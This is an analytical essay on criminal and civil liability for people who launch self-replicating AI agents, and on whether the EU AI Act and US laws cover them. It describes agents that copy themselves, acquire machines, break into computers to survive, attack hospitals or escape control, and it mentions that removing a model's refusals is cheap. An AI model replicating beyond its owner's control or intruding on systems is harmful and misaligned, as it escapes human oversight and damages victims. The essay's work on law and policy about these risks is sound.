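A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, America's main law against hacking. He appealed, arguing that he had never intended any damage. In 1991 the appeals court ruled that the government had to prove only that he intended to enter the computers without authorisation. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

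This precedent applies well to someone who tells an agent to spread by breaking into computers. That person intends unauthorised access, and can't escape conviction by saying the agent spread further than they expected. It would be odd for the law to treat them more leniently because the agent chose its own targets.

American law has changed since then, and its penalties now depend partly on the state of mind of the person who released the program. Someone who intentionally causes serious damage by sending out a harmful program can get up to ten years in prison for a first offence. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also allows up to ten years for impairing computers without authorisation, and recklessness about the impairment can be enough. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish illegal access to computer systems and illegal interference with them. China's criminal law punishes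 people who deliberately create and spread destructive programs with serious consequences. In 2007, a Chinese court sentenced the man who wrote the Panda Burning Incense worm to four years in prison.

### A launcher who breaks into nothing

Suppose a person rents a server under their own name, gives an agent $1,000 and tells it to earn money honestly and copy itself. The agent rents every machine it uses, so nobody enters a computer without permission. Launching it doesn't appear to be a crime in the US, Britain, the EU or China. The agent may break a cloud company's terms of service, but that is usually a matter of contract, and the company can close the account.

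Using false documents to open accounts could be fraud, even if the agent never hacks anything. Liability is harder to establish when an agent breaks into a computer after its launcher told it only to survive, because the launcher can say they did not intend the break-in. Courts have long held people responsible for crimes they commit through an animal, a child or a machine, but only if they had the required state of mind. In America, a prosecutor might argue that the launcher strongly suspected what the agent would do and deliberately avoided finding out. That argument is easier to make after incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, because it is harder to claim that nobody could have expected a break-in.

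British law could also help by punishing launchers who don't stop an agent when they could. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress on fire and moved to another room. The House of Lords held that someone who accidentally creates a danger, realises it and makes no attempt to stop it when they could can be guilty of the resulting crime. A court might apply this to a launcher who learns that an agent is attacking hospitals and doesn't use the kill switch. But a launcher who had given up all control might be unable to do anything. The rule could therefore be easier to apply to a more careful launcher who kept a kill switch than to a reckless one who didn't, unless the court also considered the decision to give up control. No court seems to have ruled on such a case.

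Victims can sue without proving a crime. A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, altered or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case and find whoever released the agent. Even then, the victim can collect only what that person can pay, and an individual could not pay for even a small fraction of the damage that NotPetya did.

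### New laws on AI

Most recent AI laws apply to companies that develop models, not to people who launch agents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, from 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The risks it covers include a model escaping the control of its developer or user, which may not describe a deliberate release, because the user gives up control voluntarily. They also include severe harm from autonomous conduct that would be a crime, such as theft, if a person did it, and this description fits a deliberate release better. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in July 2026, also seems aimed mainly at developers.

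The introductory text of the EU's AI Act lists models that copy themselves among the possible risks of the most powerful general-purpose systems. Developers of such systems have to assess and reduce these risks, even if they publish the weights. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Smaller models may fall below that line. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Alibaba said it trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same amount for Qwen3.6-27B, the total would be

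6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴,

or a little over half the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model because of what it can do, but the model that spread across four machines in Air and colleagues' demonstration might not be covered automatically.

The Act constrains hobbyists even less. Its duties for people who use AI systems don't apply to purely personal, non-professional activity. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who alters a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that amount.

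### Would a new offence help?

Criminal law mostly deters people whom the police can find and who care about going to prison. The artists, entrepreneurs and researchers who have launched agents openly would probably obey a clear rule. States can ignore such a rule, and someone who wants to destroy humanity won't be deterred by a ten-year prison sentence. A launcher can also be in a country with no suitable law. Prosecutors in the Philippines had to drop the case against the suspected author of the ILOVEYOU worm because the country had no law against releasing worms when it spread in 2000. The country passed one within weeks, but it couldn't be applied to him retroactively.

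Legislators could make it an offence to launch a self-replicating agent onto the open internet without a permit and a reliable way to stop it. The EU already requires official consent before anyone deliberately releases a genetically modified organism, whether or not it later does any harm. The offence would need to cover only agents that can obtain new machines outside their owner's control, because ordinary cloud software also starts extra copies of itself when it is busy. Under such a law, police could act when they discovered the launch, without waiting for the agent to break into something.
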